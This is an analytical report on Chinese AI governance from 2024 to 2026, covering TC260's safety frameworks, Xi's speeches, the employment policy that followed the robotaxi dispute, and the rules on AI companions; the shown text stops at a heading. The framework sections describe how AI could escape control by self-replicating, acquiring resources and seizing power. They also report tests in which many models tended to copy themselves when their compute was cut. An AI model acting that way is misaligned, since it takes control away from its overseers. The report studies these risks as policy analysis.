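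The dangers listed in the answer, from changes in employment to effects on social stability, come almost word for word from the State Council's 2017 AI plan. Although seven years had passed and chatbots had arrived, this official explanation of the Party's most important sentence on AI safety added no new dangers to the list, which does not include AI acting outside human control.

But the tone had changed. The guide tells officials to learn from cases of "development first, governance later" and to give up growth "at the expense of safety". It says that a disruptive technology may carry unpredictable risks, and that officials should look for weaknesses in each innovation and deal with them promptly. This advice could justify strict precautions against extreme risks, and it goes further than the usual call to balance development and security. The guide also cites the Bletchley summit and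 the Global Initiative as reasons for China to act, which shows that diplomacy influenced domestic policy, at least in how the Party justified its decision to members.

Academic commentary on the decision focused more on economics. Zhang and Li (2025), in *Establishing an Artificial Intelligence Security Regulator System in China*, presented oversight as a necessary response to AI's risks, but also as a way to remove obstacles to growth and modernise government. Both worked at an institute of industrial economics, which may explain this focus. The Central Committee's instruction was so vague that each institution could interpret it according to its own concerns.

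### The first AI Safety Governance Framework

On 9 September 2024, less than two months after the plenum, TC260 published version 1.0 of its *AI Safety Governance Framework*, which it describes as a means of implementing the Global Initiative. The China Media Project also links the Framework to the plenum decision. This is plausible, but TC260 doesn't mention the plenum in the introduction and may have begun drafting before it met.

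The Framework divides risks into two classes. Inherent risks come from flaws in the technology, and application risks come from how people use it. (Version 2.0 added wider effects on society as a class of their own.) There are 26 entries:

| Class | Group | Entries | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inherent | Models and algorithms | 6 | Decisions nobody can explain; false output |
| Inherent | Data | 4 | Poisoned training data; leaks |
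| Inherent | AI systems | 3 | Backdoors; foreign limits on chips and software |
| Application | Cyberspace | 5 | Harmful content; cyberattacks |
| Application | Real world | 3 | Crime; help with weapons of mass destruction |
| Application | Cognitive | 2 | Feeds that narrow people's views; "cognitive warfare" |
| Application | Ethical | 3 | Discrimination; upset social order; uncontrollable AI |

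Ideological security appears in the first entry under application risks, alongside false information and threats to national security. Uncontrollable AI is the last of the 26 entries. Its entry is a single sentence, 32 words long in the official English version, in a document of about 27 pages.

In that sentence TC260 describes a future in which AI obtains outside resources by itself, copies itself, becomes self-aware, seeks power and tries to take control from humans. The other steps could form a practical sequence without self-awareness. A system with access to money and computers could copy itself to places where its developers can't delete it, and would then be harder to stop. The drafters may have included self-awareness because Chinese researchers such as Liu and colleagues already treated machine consciousness as a source of danger.

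The English and Chinese versions differ slightly. In English, "there is a risk" of this happening, but in the China Media Project's closer translation of the Chinese, it is only "not ruled out". The heading also places the danger "in the future", which none of the other 25 headings does. TC260 evidently thought the possibility serious enough to publish, but it committed itself to very little in the Chinese wording.

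Oddly, TC260 classed a struggle for control between humans and machines as an ethical risk. The neighbouring entry concerns AI's effects on "traditional social order", including people's views on jobs, having children and education. The drafters may have used the ethical category for long-term and speculative problems that fitted nowhere else.

The phrase "loss of control" itself appears elsewhere in the Framework, in the entry on economic and social security, where it refers more loosely to systems in areas such as energy or traffic that fail because of improper use or an outside attack. *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), from Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS), found that Chinese writing had no established definition of the term for AI. The glossary distinguishes two meanings: a thing no longer operates as its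 rules or users require, or people have lost the ability to manage it. A broken traffic system could fit both meanings without having any aims of its own.

### What the Framework proposed to do about it

A table at the end of the Framework matches each risk with technical countermeasures. The only one listed for uncontrollable AI is that AI systems in government departments, critical infrastructure and areas that affect public safety and health should have efficient "emergency management and control measures". TC260 doesn't specify what these measures are, and it assigns the same countermeasure to the risk of upsetting the traditional social order.

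Suppose a company is testing a new model in its own laboratory, and the model copies itself onto a rented server abroad. The countermeasure wouldn't apply, because the model isn't yet in use at a hospital or a power company. Even if it were, an emergency switch at the hospital wouldn't stop the copy on the server. The measure is better suited to loss of control in the looser sense, in which a system malfunctions and its operator needs to shut it down quickly.

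TC260 was more concrete about the danger that someone will use AI to build nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. It told developers to keep sensitive data on these weapons out of their training data and to track how customers end up using their systems. A company could begin to carry out these steps, though they might not stop a determined expert.

Other parts of the Framework could help with uncontrollable AI, though that isn't their specific purpose. The Framework recommends that developers work on reliable alignment algorithms and test models in a "sandbox", an isolated computing environment. It says institutions in key sectors should keep AI under human control, avoid relying on it completely and be able to switch to human or traditional methods after an accident. It also says the state should support research into why AI systems make the decisions they do.

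TC260's most promising proposal was to register AI systems whose "computing and reasoning capacities" pass a threshold, and to require safety protection for them from design and training through maintenance. Unlike the existing test, which is based on a service's public reach, a capability threshold could cover a powerful model the public had never used. But TC260 gave no figure for the threshold, and its framework was non-binding, so it couldn't oblige anyone to register.

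The China Media Project calls the Framework as a whole more a roadmap, or even a wish list, than law. The document gave official recognition to the danger of uncontrollable AI in September 2024, but TC260 didn't describe a test for the behaviour it warned about or ask companies to report it. The CAC, in contrast, did require model developers to prepare political test questions.

### Human control of nuclear weapons

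On 16 November 2024 Xi and US President Joe Biden met in Lima during a summit of Pacific economies. They affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and called for care in developing military AI. The two governments agreed on little else about AI at the time. MIRI cites the agreement as a sign that China is willing to cooperate on AI.

In the Framework, losing control means that people can no longer stop an AI system, while the Lima statement concerns who has the authority to order a nuclear strike. A government could break the Lima commitment with an AI system it fully controlled, by setting it to launch under certain conditions. An AI system could also copy itself across the internet so that nobody could shut it down, while every nuclear weapon remained under human control.

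The two dangers can overlap, because a system that behaved unexpectedly would be much more dangerous if a government had let it launch weapons. Zhang Jun had treated them separately in his UN speech, mentioning first risks beyond human control and then "autonomous machine killing". Even without advanced AI, Chinese and American generals have a reason to keep the launch decision for themselves, because a computer error could start a nuclear war.

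The leaders' statement was short and included no way to verify that either side complied. It also did not cover AI that only advises. An officer might receive a software warning of incoming missiles and a recommended response, with a few minutes left to decide. A human would still make the decision, but with little chance to check whether the software was right.

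## 2025: extreme risks move into planning and standards

On 20 January 2025 the Chinese start-up DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight "reasoning" model, which works through a problem in steps before it answers. R1 performed nearly as well as the best American systems, and its success unsettled financial markets worldwide. Li Qiang and Xi both met the company's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, that winter.

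Before R1, officials in Beijing could think of the most dangerous AI as something an American company might build. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, point out that new dangers could now appear first in a Chinese laboratory. They add that a home-grown model might give the leadership more trouble than a foreign one, because China's internet controls keep most citizens away from foreign chatbots. They give reasons for the leadership to worry, but don't show that anyone in the Politburo saw it that way. R1 also gave officials a reason to hurry. In August 2025 the State Council published its "AI+" opinions, which encourage nearly every industry to adopt AI faster over the following ten years and stress the value of open-source models.

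### Ding Xuexiang at Davos

The day after R1 appeared, Ding Xuexiang spoke at the World Economic Forum in Davos. Ding is the executive vice premier, one of seven members of the Politburo Standing Committee and the head of the Party's science and technology commission. He called unchecked competition between countries over AI a "grey rhino", a term for a highly probable but neglected danger, and said that China would not take part in reckless competition. He also compared safety to a car's brakes, since a driver on a highway can't accelerate with confidence unless the brakes work.

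Concordia AI, a Beijing-based AI safety organisation, sees the speech as a sign of greater concern. Its *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) notes that top officials rarely call a specific risk a grey rhino, and that government action tended to accompany the term when they used it about finance. But Ding applied the term to the race between countries, a convenient warning for a government under American export controls. He also complained that AI must not become a "game for the rich", and he used even his image of the brakes to argue for faster development. The speech matters mostly because Ding far outranked the ambassador and the vice minister who had delivered China's warnings in 2023.

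### The national emergency plan

On 25 February the government released a revised National Emergency Response Plan, replacing one from 2005. The plan covers how the Party leadership and the State Council handle the gravest emergencies. It sorts emergencies into natural disasters, accidents, public health events and "social security" events, such as terrorism, mass protest and financial shocks (Zhengzhou Daily, 2025). The definitions of these categories don't mention AI. Cybersecurity and data incidents count as accidents, along with factory and nuclear accidents.

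Elsewhere, the plan includes AI in a list of risks that the authorities have to monitor, along with earthquakes, infectious diseases, animal epidemics and financial anomalies. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) concludes from this that the authorities are seriously considering AI catastrophes on the scale of a major natural disaster. The list alone isn't enough to support this conclusion, because it also covers events that don't have to kill anyone, such as an outbreak of swine fever or an unusual movement in the bond market. The plan's phrase for the AI risk uses *anquan*, so it could refer to accidents, attacks or political content.

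Three days after the plan came out, the Politburo held a study session on building a "safer China". Xi placed AI under public security, alongside disaster prevention, workplace accidents, food and medicine, and cybersecurity. The Third Plenum had classified it similarly the previous July. In May the State Council's information office published a white paper on national security that, according to Zhang and colleagues, promises "agile governance" and a rapid response for new technologies such as AI. The white paper's table of contents has a separate heading on keeping political security first.

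The guidelines that TC260 issued on 22 September for companies with generative AI services give the best indication of what officials meant by an AI emergency. According to AI Safety in China, they cover three kinds of incident: harmful content, damage to or leaks of data, and cyberattacks. Companies grade each incident from 1 to 4 by the importance of the service or data, the loss to the business and the harm to society. Large-scale AI misinformation that threatens national security is an example of the most serious level, and a mass leak of sensitive personal data is one level lower.

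The national guidelines came five months after Xi asked for an emergency response system for AI. They tell companies to set up response teams, hold drills, monitor their models' inputs and outputs, and report significant incidents to regulators. To contain an incident, a company might suspend the service or retrain the model. The guidelines use political misinformation to illustrate the worst case. TC260 mentions AI that shares hacking techniques, but doesn't deal with biological weapons or with a model that resists its operators. The committee may have preferred incidents that companies had already faced.

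### Xi's April study session

Xi had made that request on 25 April, at the Politburo's first study session on AI since 2018. Xinhua's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025) summarises his speech in six paragraphs, one of them about risk. Xi said AI brought "unprecedented risks and challenges" along with unprecedented opportunities. To keep AI safe, reliable and controllable, he wanted faster work on laws, policies, application rules and ethical guidelines, as well as systems to monitor the technology, warn of risks early and respond to emergencies.

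He used "controllable" in two senses. In the paragraph on risk, the word could mean several things, including human control of AI. Earlier in the speech, he called for chips and basic software that were "autonomously controllable" (自主可控), meaning that China could make them without foreign suppliers. He gave more attention to that demand, and to industry, data and talent, than to risk.

In *Forum*, Webster and Loke collected reactions from specialists, who disagreed about how much had changed. Scott Singer called the speech Xi's most direct acknowledgement of AI safety concerns so far and expected regulation soon. Helen Toner of CSET was struck by how closely it followed earlier Party messages, with no mention of generative AI, AI agents or superintelligence. Gabriel Wagner and Jason Zhou of Concordia AI had never seen the leadership call AI risks "unprecedented" and thought a full paragraph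 on safety was unusual for such a document, but they noted that Xi named no particular danger. They thought it plausible but unconfirmed that the Politburo had discussed extreme risks.

Zheng Nanning, of Xi'an Jiaotong University, briefed the Politburo in April. Toner took the choice of an older specialist in computer vision as a sign that the leaders had little interest in the newest developments. But Concordia AI's *Special Edition* reports that in July Zheng publicly warned that people could lose control of AI through "recursive self-improvement", in which a system repeatedly builds better versions of itself. He may have told the Politburo the same thing, though Xinhua's summary leaves out what he said.

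Singer's forecast did not come true in 2025, at least for extreme risks. The year's main results were the September guidelines, a new version of the Framework and an article in the Cybersecurity Law, none of which requires developers to test for such risks. Xi expressed a much clearer worry about the Party's control of public discourse when the Politburo discussed online content in November. In its introduction to Xinhua's *At the 23rd Collective Study Session of the Chinese Communist Party* (2025), CSET observes that he appeared to see AI more as a help than a threat to that control.

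### A safety institute with no laboratory

Singer also thought the April speech lent credibility to the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA). Its founders launched it in February 2025 at an event alongside the AI Action Summit in Paris. They presented it as China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes of Britain, the United States and other countries. Governments set up those institutes to study dangerous capabilities in advanced models, and the first two date from the Bletchley summit.

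CnAISDA is a network of eight existing institutions. The academic members are Tsinghua University, Peking University and the Institute of Automation at the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The laboratories are the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, the Shanghai AI Lab and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute. The other two members are think tanks under the industry ministry, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) and the China Center for Information Industry Development. The people who built it include Andrew Yao, Xue Lan and Zeng Yi, all of whom had warned about extreme risks for years, and Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister. Fu said the government supported the association, but its exact relationship with the government is unclear.

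The British institute began with about £50 million a year and had more than 100 full-time staff by mid-2025. It tests models itself, for example to see whether they could help a beginner carry out a cyberattack. It depends largely on companies' cooperation, but its staff can examine what the companies provide. Singer and colleagues found no separate staff, research team or budget at CnAISDA in June 2025. Its address and telephone number were Tsinghua's, and its website was only in English.

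Some members of CnAISDA, such as CAICT, the Shanghai AI Lab and the Beijing Academy, have tested models on their own initiative. They checked for conventional Chinese concerns, such as answers that harm the nation's image, and for help with making dangerous chemicals. But nobody has given the network the job of testing Chinese models before release. Singer and colleagues suspect that the government backed CnAISDA mainly to have a seat in international discussions, while its experts are sincerely worried. The network's name seems aimed at two audiences, since "safety" comes before "development" in English and after it in Chinese.

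The English and Chinese versions of the proposals that the association presented in Paris differ in a similar way. The English text refers to "early warning thresholds" for AI systems that could bring catastrophic or existential risks, while the Chinese text mentions warnings about such systems but not thresholds. Setting a threshold would require somebody to decide what to measure and what result was too dangerous, which a call for warnings does not.

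CnAISDA had some influence on companies. In December 2024, seventeen of them, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Baidu, had signed voluntary safety commitments through an industry alliance guided by the industry ministry. They promised to maintain safety teams and test models before release. At a CnAISDA session in July 2025, the commitments gained a clause on assessing the abuse of AI in "frontier fields", and five more companies signed them. Zhang and colleagues write that DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for self-replication and hacking ability, but it hasn't published the results.

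### Li Qiang and the Action Plan

The July session took place at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, which Premier Li Qiang opened on 26 July. Li said that AI's risks had drawn wide attention and that balancing development and security urgently required more consensus. He proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization and announced a Global AI Governance Action Plan, days after the White House published its own AI plan.

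The Action Plan builds on Xi's Global Initiative of 2023. The American National Standards Institute's *China Announces Action Plan for Global AI Governance* (2025) lists the plan's main subjects as infrastructure, industrial uses, data quality and security, openness, sustainability and help for countries with less access to AI. Most of these concern the spread of AI. The strongest warnings in Shanghai came from scientists. Chinese and foreign researchers signed a "Shanghai Consensus" that called for red lines and systems that are safe by design, and Geoffrey Hinton privately discussed safety with Chinese officials.

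The proposed organisation may also have weakened CnAISDA. Geopolitechs predicted in September that the new organisation would take over as China's main vehicle for international work on AI safety. If so, the experts most concerned about catastrophe would have lost some standing to a body with much broader aims.

### Framework 2.0

TC260 published the second version of its AI Safety Governance Framework on 15 September 2025. The CAC guided the work, and the national computer emergency centre, CNCERT/CC, brought together research institutes, AI organisations and companies to write it. The acknowledgements include Alibaba and Huawei. The framework says in its preface that AI had advanced "beyond expectation", and cites reasoning models and small, efficient open models that many more people could run. DeepSeek had released both kinds that January.

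The largest change of principle concerns loss of control. Jiang (2025), in *Framework seeks to keep AI in line*, reports that the drafters added a governance principle, absent from version 1.0, on trustworthy applications and preventing loss of control. In an appendix, they explain that for AI to be "trustworthy", people should keep the final decision at critical stages of a system's operation, and developers should align systems with human values.

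Version 1.0 had already described a possible AI that acquires resources, copies itself and seeks power. Version 2.0 added that this might follow a sudden, unexpected "leap" in intelligence, though it remained cautious and said only that such a future "cannot be excluded". The possibility of a leap matters for regulators because a yearly test might catch a dangerous ability that develops slowly, but a leap between two tests would leave only the safeguards already in place.

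The *AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* is more definite about weapons. It explains that models' broad training data may include the basic science of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and that some systems also look up documents to use in their answers, which is called "retrieval-augmented generation". Terrorists could exploit both. One remedy it proposes, as version 1.0 did, is to keep sensitive material out of the training data, but that wouldn't help if a system found the same material through a search. A government white paper on arms control from late 2025 raised the combination of AI with dual-use chemicals but not AI's other possible contributions to weapons or cyberattacks, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*.

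Sheehan and Singer judge the passage on open-weight models to be the first authoritative Chinese discussion of their risks. A flaw in a popular model can spread to every product that other companies build on it, and criminals can retrain an open model for their own purposes. The drafters propose only to assess more thoroughly how flaws spread, which does not address criminal use. Proposing more would have been awkward because the State Council had praised open-source models the month before.

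For "extreme situations" the drafters suggest circuit breakers and one-click control. A circuit breaker presumably halts a system automatically when something goes wrong, while one-click control lets a person halt it with a single command. Both could work well for a model on its developer's own machines, but whoever downloads an open-weight model controls whether they are used. Neither measure would stop a copy that a model had already made elsewhere. AI Safety in China reports that researchers at the Shanghai AI Lab put 21 language models into situations such as a surge in demand or a cut in their computing resources, and more than half showed a tendency to copy themselves without control.

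The drafters went further than before on prevention. They organised their safety advice by stage, from research to everyday use, and included a way for developers to restore an earlier version of a model. They also introduced a scheme for grading risk. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, from a European project that follows Chinese standards, lists the scheme's three factors (what the AI is for, how intelligent it is and how widely people use it) and five levels, from low to "extremely serious".

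The scheme counts intelligence as well as reach, so it could cover an experimental agent that only a laboratory's staff use. The older test of "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capacity" would miss such an agent. TC260 left regulators in each industry to adapt the scheme, so in September 2025 it was not yet binding.

Chinese experts saw the inclusion of extreme risks as the main news. Hong Yanqing, a professor of cybersecurity at the Beijing Institute of Technology, wrote that the Framework had brought "the existential risks that AI might bring" into policy considerations. Wang Yingchun, of the Shanghai AI Lab, called the shift towards human control a "major leap" in governance thinking, which he saw as aimed at protecting national security, social stability and the long-term survival of humanity. He listed the Party's usual concerns first, but the survival of humanity is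 a remarkable addition to them. His comments carry some official weight because the CAC published them on its website. However, both men were explaining a new policy document to the public, and such explanations seldom discuss what the document leaves out.

### Written for Chinese regulators or for foreigners

Framework 2.0 would be weaker evidence of Beijing's priorities if it was meant mainly to impress other governments, and there are some signs that it was. TC260 wrote that it had created the first version to implement the Global AI Governance Initiative, a diplomatic document, and it published official English translations of both versions. The framework also calls for countries to share information about AI threats.

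Sheehan and Singer nevertheless think the main readers are Chinese ministries, standards bodies and developers. TC260 released the text during China's cybersecurity week. At the UN General Assembly a week later, China instead presented an initiative on international cooperation in using AI. Four months after the first version appeared, TC260 had also published a draft plan for domestic standards to put it into practice, and some of those standards, on labelling AI content, took effect in 2025. Ten days after the second version, the committee invited organisations to help write a national standard on grading risk.

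Later events support them. In April 2026, TC260 named grading, agent safety and safety "guardrails" among its priorities for the year, according to AI Safety in China. TC260 had proposed a guide to guardrails in the January 2025 draft plan, specifically as a response to loss of control.

But Chinese officials who read the text won't necessarily act on every part of it. The labelling standards dealt with a problem that the CAC had regulated since 2023, so it would probably have written them without the Framework. The planned standards on loss of control are a better test of whether officials act on the Framework, because no existing campaign or ministry required them. They were still only plans when TC260 issued version 3.0 in September 2026.

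### The Cybersecurity Law and the five-year plan

On 28 October 2025 the legislature amended the Cybersecurity Law for the first time since it took effect in 2017. The new Article 20 commits the state in general terms to supporting and overseeing AI, and to using AI to protect networks. No other 2025 text on AI risk has higher legal force, but the article mentions no particular risk and creates no new duties for developers.

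The Party's Central Committee adopted its proposals for the 2026–2030 five-year plan on 23 October. On AI, the proposals mostly call for adoption across the economy. They also call for stronger governance through laws, policies, rules for applying AI and ethical guidelines, which Xi had listed in the same order in April. A separate passage on national security lists AI with data, biology and space among the new fields where China should build up its capabilities. Ministries have to follow these proposals when they write their own plans, so the wording can bring money and staff to AI safety. It can also bring them to cyber defence or censorship, because the Central Committee didn't specify which dangers it had in mind.

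Two state-linked institutes were more specific that autumn. In a long report on AI safety, CAICT, the industry ministry's think tank, accepted that people might lose control of highly advanced AI, but ranked this as a medium-to-low priority for governance because it was unlikely in the near term. Li Yan heads the technology and cybersecurity institute at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a think tank close to the security services. In an interview, she named two global dangers, putting loss of control over self-learning AI systems ahead of a great power misjudging its rivals. Less than a year earlier, an essay on AI and national security from another part of the same think tank had not explicitly mentioned loss of control.

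## 2024 to 2026: jobs, AI companions and social stability

After 2024, Chinese AI specialists took the risk to jobs more seriously, as they did loss of control. Early that year, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment asked about twelve people who inform government and company policy in China to rank seven AI risks, including catastrophic ones, by how much they worried about each over the next decade. The effect on jobs came sixth. When he repeated the exercise in early 2026, it came second, virtually tied with misinformation and far ahead of the rest, he writes in *China is getting worried about AI & jobs*. He calls the surveys very unscientific, but official documents moved in the same direction.

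Before 2025, most of China's binding AI rules dealt with what people read, watch and post. That year officials began to write more about how AI might affect livelihoods, and by the end of the year they were drafting rules on emotional attachment to chatbots.

### The Wuhan robotaxis

Baidu launched its Apollo Go robotaxis in Wuhan in August 2022. By the summer of 2024 it had more than 500 of them in the city of 13.7 million, according to the Bangkok Post's *Baidu robotaxis draw complaints from human drivers*. Some had run around the clock with no staff on board since March.

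On 20 June a local taxi company, Wuhan Jianshe, wrote to the authorities that four of its drivers had stopped work since April and that others faced much lower pay (TechNode, 2024). The company had 159 taxis. Its letter discussed ride-hailing apps, which had been taking fares for years, at greater length than robotaxis. But the part that spread online was its accusation that technology companies were "snatching the rice bowls" of drivers, a common Chinese expression for taking away someone's livelihood. Taxi drivers also petitioned the city's transport authority to limit the robotaxi service.

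On 7 July someone posted a video of a robotaxi hitting a pedestrian, according to Newsgd's *"Apollo Go" Robotaxi opens passenger tests in 11 cities*. The pedestrian had been jaywalking and was not badly hurt, and people online disagreed about who was at fault. The argument about jobs kept growing anyway. By 10 July Apollo Go was among the ten most popular hashtags on Weibo, according to NBC New York (2024).

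Residents also called the cars "silly radishes", a pun on the service's Chinese name, because the cars drove slowly and caused traffic jams. The state newspaper China Daily covered the dispute too. *Solutions to be searched as robotaxis gain in popularity* (Li, 2024) described footage of a robotaxi that had stopped in front of an empty plastic bag.

Wuhan had an estimated 24,000 conventional cab drivers, according to Fortune (2024). Nationwide, more than 7 million people had registered as ride-hailing drivers by the end of May 2024, about twice as many as in July 2021. Some of them had probably turned to driving when other work became scarce, so they had few other ways to earn a living.

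The dispute did not deter other cities. Sixth Tone (2024) reported that week that Changsha and Jinan had announced plans for robotaxi tests, and that Baidu's shares had made their largest daily gain in over a year. The effect on national policy was less visible. Several influential members of China's AI policy community separately told Sheehan that the outcry had made officials take both job losses and the public's fear of them seriously.

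Sheehan finds this reaction out of proportion to a short-lived online argument. One person told him that drivers had also organised a kind of strike, repeatedly hailing robotaxis and cancelling at the last minute until the system stopped working. A strike would explain the alarm, because the Party closely watches collective action over economic grievances. Sheehan searched for a record of one and found none. The story may be a rumour, or censors may have removed the evidence.

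### Why officials had expected enough new jobs

Officials had known for years that AI might destroy jobs. The State Council mentioned changes in employment in its 2017 AI plan and proposed retraining. Sheehan guesses that officials felt so little urgency because of their own experience.

A senior official of about sixty has lived through one economic upheaval after another. State-owned companies laid off 25 million workers between 1998 and 2001. Hundreds of millions of people moved to cities. Yet output per person rose about 25-fold between 1980 and 2020, and most people ended up with better work than their parents had. An official who had seen this could reasonably expect AI to follow the same course: some workers would lose out, the economy would grow, and new jobs would absorb most of them. (Older workers laid off in the north-east fared much worse, as Sheehan acknowledges.)

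That expectation depends on growth raising ordinary wages, which it largely stopped doing after the Covid lockdowns ended in late 2022. Exports of advanced goods boomed, but many employees had their pay cut and young people struggled to find work. Official youth unemployment reached 21.3% in June 2023. Overall urban unemployment averaged a much lower 5.2% in 2025, and cities added 12.67 million jobs, according to Li (2026), in *China drafts policies to buoy job market amid tech, trade shift*. The 5.2% average covers all ages, so it can hide a bad job market for graduates.

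Nobody has established how much of this is due to AI. Li Lixing and Wang Anqi (2026), economists at Peking University, reviewed the research and concluded that AI's effect on inequality depends on whether employers adopt it, which tasks it replaces and how companies reorganise. They ask for better measurement of real adoption and for studies of young and entry-level workers in particular, evidence that Chinese officials did not have when they began to act.

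The two versions of TC260's Framework show the change in tone. The September 2024 version said that AI was "transforming traditional views on employment" and listed this among the ethical risks, treating the problem as partly one of attitudes. A year later, Framework 2.0 focused on demand for workers instead. It said that labour was losing value as a factor of production while capital, technology and data gained importance, with "a significant decline in demand for traditional labor".

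The State Council's "AI+" opinions of August 2025 had already asked for "employment risk assessments" of AI applications and for innovation to be steered towards uses that create jobs. Sheehan expected the assessments to come to nothing, but within months a standards committee had finalised general, voluntary guidance on how to carry them out for generative AI.

### What the government did in 2026

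On 27 January 2026 the labour ministry promised a document on AI and employment, which took almost nine months to appear. In the meantime, the new five-year plan, approved in March, included a sentence on dealing with the effect of AI and other new technologies on jobs. In June the State Council issued an employment plan for 2026 to 2030. It orders officials to track how AI creates and destroys jobs (Stan, 2026, *China's five-year plan targets AI's impact on jobs*) and gives priority to stable employment in labour-intensive industries (Huang, *China unveils 'employment-first' plan that includes developing new AI-related jobs*).

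The most concrete step in the first months of the year came from a labour dispute at a Beijing company, which had dismissed an employee because AI could now do the job. Chinese law allows an employer to end a contract when the "objective circumstances" on which it was based change materially. The arbitrator ruled that the arrival of AI was not such a change, and Beijing's labour bureau publicised the case. A Xinhua commentary quoted by Sheehan explained that the change must be unforeseeable and beyond the parties' control, whereas a company chooses to adopt AI and should bear the risk itself.

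Arbitration of this kind protects people who already have an employment contract. It does nothing for graduates whose first jobs were never advertised, and little for ride-hailing drivers without such a contract. Sheehan suspects that the authorities see arbitration as a way to slow the transition and buy time. He asks whether this could last if companies faced stronger competition, but suggests that China's dominance of manufacturing supply chains may ease the pressure.

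The promised document was dated 16 October and made public a week later. In these Opinions on AI and employment, the State Council's General Office set out 18 tasks. Many concern training, new occupations and support for small firms. Others tell officials to slow or cushion the loss of jobs:

- They should promote AI first where workers are scarce or the work is dangerous, and be cautious about its scope and pace in labour-intensive industries.
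- When they review AI projects in fields with controls on market access, they must also assess the risk to employment if a project could cause a large shock. Elsewhere they assess the risk as circumstances allow.
- They should encourage companies to try an "unemployment buffer period", with advance notice for affected workers and help in moving to other jobs.

If a permit for a thousand more robotaxis fell under those controls, city officials would have to estimate how many drivers might lose their income, and the relevant departments would have to help those drivers find other work. The General Office doesn't say that a bad result should stop the project. It also sets no penalty for a company that gives no notice, since it presents the buffer period only as something to explore.

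Under the monitoring plan, government departments are to share data on industry and employment, build early-warning models for particular regions and sectors, and survey which jobs AI creates and replaces. The General Office also placed AI under the existing arrangements for preventing mass unemployment, so officials must prepare contingency plans for it. AiSeek's *China prepares AI safety rules spanning development to deployment* (2026) reports that in early November the NDRC repeated the promise to monitor displacement and protect affected workers while announcing work on AI legislation.

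Several Chinese scholars wanted more than the Opinions offer. Liu Enzhi of Tsinghua University called for a basic safety net that would give workers a stable income during the transition, according to Yicai Global's *China Issues Guidelines to Mitigate AI's Impact on Jobs* (2026). Wei Qijia, a researcher at a centre under the NDRC, proposed regulating job losses that bring society no benefit. The Opinions promise prompt payment of existing unemployment insurance and a wider trial of injury insurance for gig workers, but no new income for people AI has replaced. Xi has warned against "welfarism" since at least 2021, arguing that generous benefits breed idleness, and Sheehan takes this as a firm limit for now.

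Officials have also tried to manage the public mood. In the Opinions, the General Office asks for publicity that creates a "good social atmosphere" for employment. Earlier in the year, an article in the state newspaper Science and Technology Daily had given "controllable" yet another meaning by applying it to the public's fear as well as to AI. Its headline argued that both AI and "technological anxiety" must be controllable. The article asked companies not to exaggerate what AI can do, and platforms to stop telling people that they would fall behind without it.

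Publicizing good news about AI jobs is part of the same effort. Xinhua's *China to launch initiative to boost employment amid AI advances* (2026) reported that advertisements for AI jobs on one recruitment platform had risen by 789% in a year, and Xinhua's *China issues guidelines to promote employment amid AI advances* (2026) repeated the figure two weeks later. Neither report gives the number of jobs, and a former taxi driver is unlikely to qualify for many of them.

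### Rules for AI companions

On 27 December 2025 the CAC published draft rules on "human-like" AI services, which imitate a person's character and way of talking and form an emotional connection with the user. In some products the AI plays a friend, a lover or a dead relative. The final version came out on 10 April 2026 and took effect on 15 July. Four other bodies signed it with the CAC: the NDRC, the industry ministry, the police ministry and the market regulator. The CAC's draft and the final text, which the law firm City-Yuwa (2026) has translated into Japanese in full, differ in several ways:

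| Subject | Draft, December 2025 | Final rules, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Services covered | Human-like AI that interacts emotionally with users | Only continuing emotional interaction; ordinary customer service, work assistants and teaching tools are exempt |
| Minors | Emotional companionship with a guardian's consent | No virtual partners or relatives; a guardian's consent for other human-like services under the age of 14 |
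| Older users | No imitation of their relatives | Guidance and prominent warnings; no ban on imitation |
| Suicide or self-harm | A person takes over the conversation, and the company calls a guardian or emergency contact | The company steps in with help and calls a guardian or emergency contact |
| Training on users' chats | Separate consent | Separate consent if the chats contain sensitive personal information |
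| Fines set by the rules | None | Up to 100,000 yuan, or 200,000 (about 30,000 dollars) if someone's life or health suffers |

The final rules bar a fifteen-year-old from having a virtual girlfriend, even with parental consent. They allow a widow to talk to an AI imitation of her late husband, which the draft would have forbidden for elderly widows.

Companies may not flatter users excessively or encourage a dependence that damages their real relationships. They may not aim to replace social contact, control users' minds or addict them. If a user shows signs of overdependence, the service must use a pop-up or similar notice to remind them that they are talking to AI. It must also remind all users about the time after every two hours of continuous use. When a user asks to leave, the service must stop promptly, so it can't urge them to stay.

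*China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here's What It's Doing About Them* (Singer and Sheehan 2026) calls the human takeover, the most striking provision in the draft, understandable but complicated. It cites the legal scholar Jeremy Daum's objection that someone who confides thoughts of suicide to a machine may believe the conversation is private, and that the sudden arrival of a stranger could make things worse. The takeover would also have required companies to keep trained staff available day and night. The CAC dropped it but kept the call to a guardian or emergency contact, so part of Daum's objection still applies.

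Singer and Sheehan also predicted that the CAC would soften the consent rule for training data, because almost all Chinese AI companies improve their models with users' conversations. The CAC did soften the rule, and it also narrowed the scope to exclude general chatbots used for work or study.

The political provisions became longer. The draft banned content that endangers national security or the nation's honour, damages ethnic unity, promotes illegal religious activity or spreads disruptive rumours. The final list adds subversion, separatism, terrorism, breaches of core socialist values, incitement of antagonism between groups, and "historical nihilism", the Party's term for accounts of the past that undermine its own. The CAC had similarly eased the burden on companies and lengthened the list of bans in its 2023 chatbot rules.

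The draft also used the phrase "loss of control" (失控) in a sentence about preventing abuse. The CAC used it loosely, presumably for services that get out of hand, since nothing in the draft concerned AI that evades its operators. The final text omits the phrase.

### Why a content regulator cares about attachment

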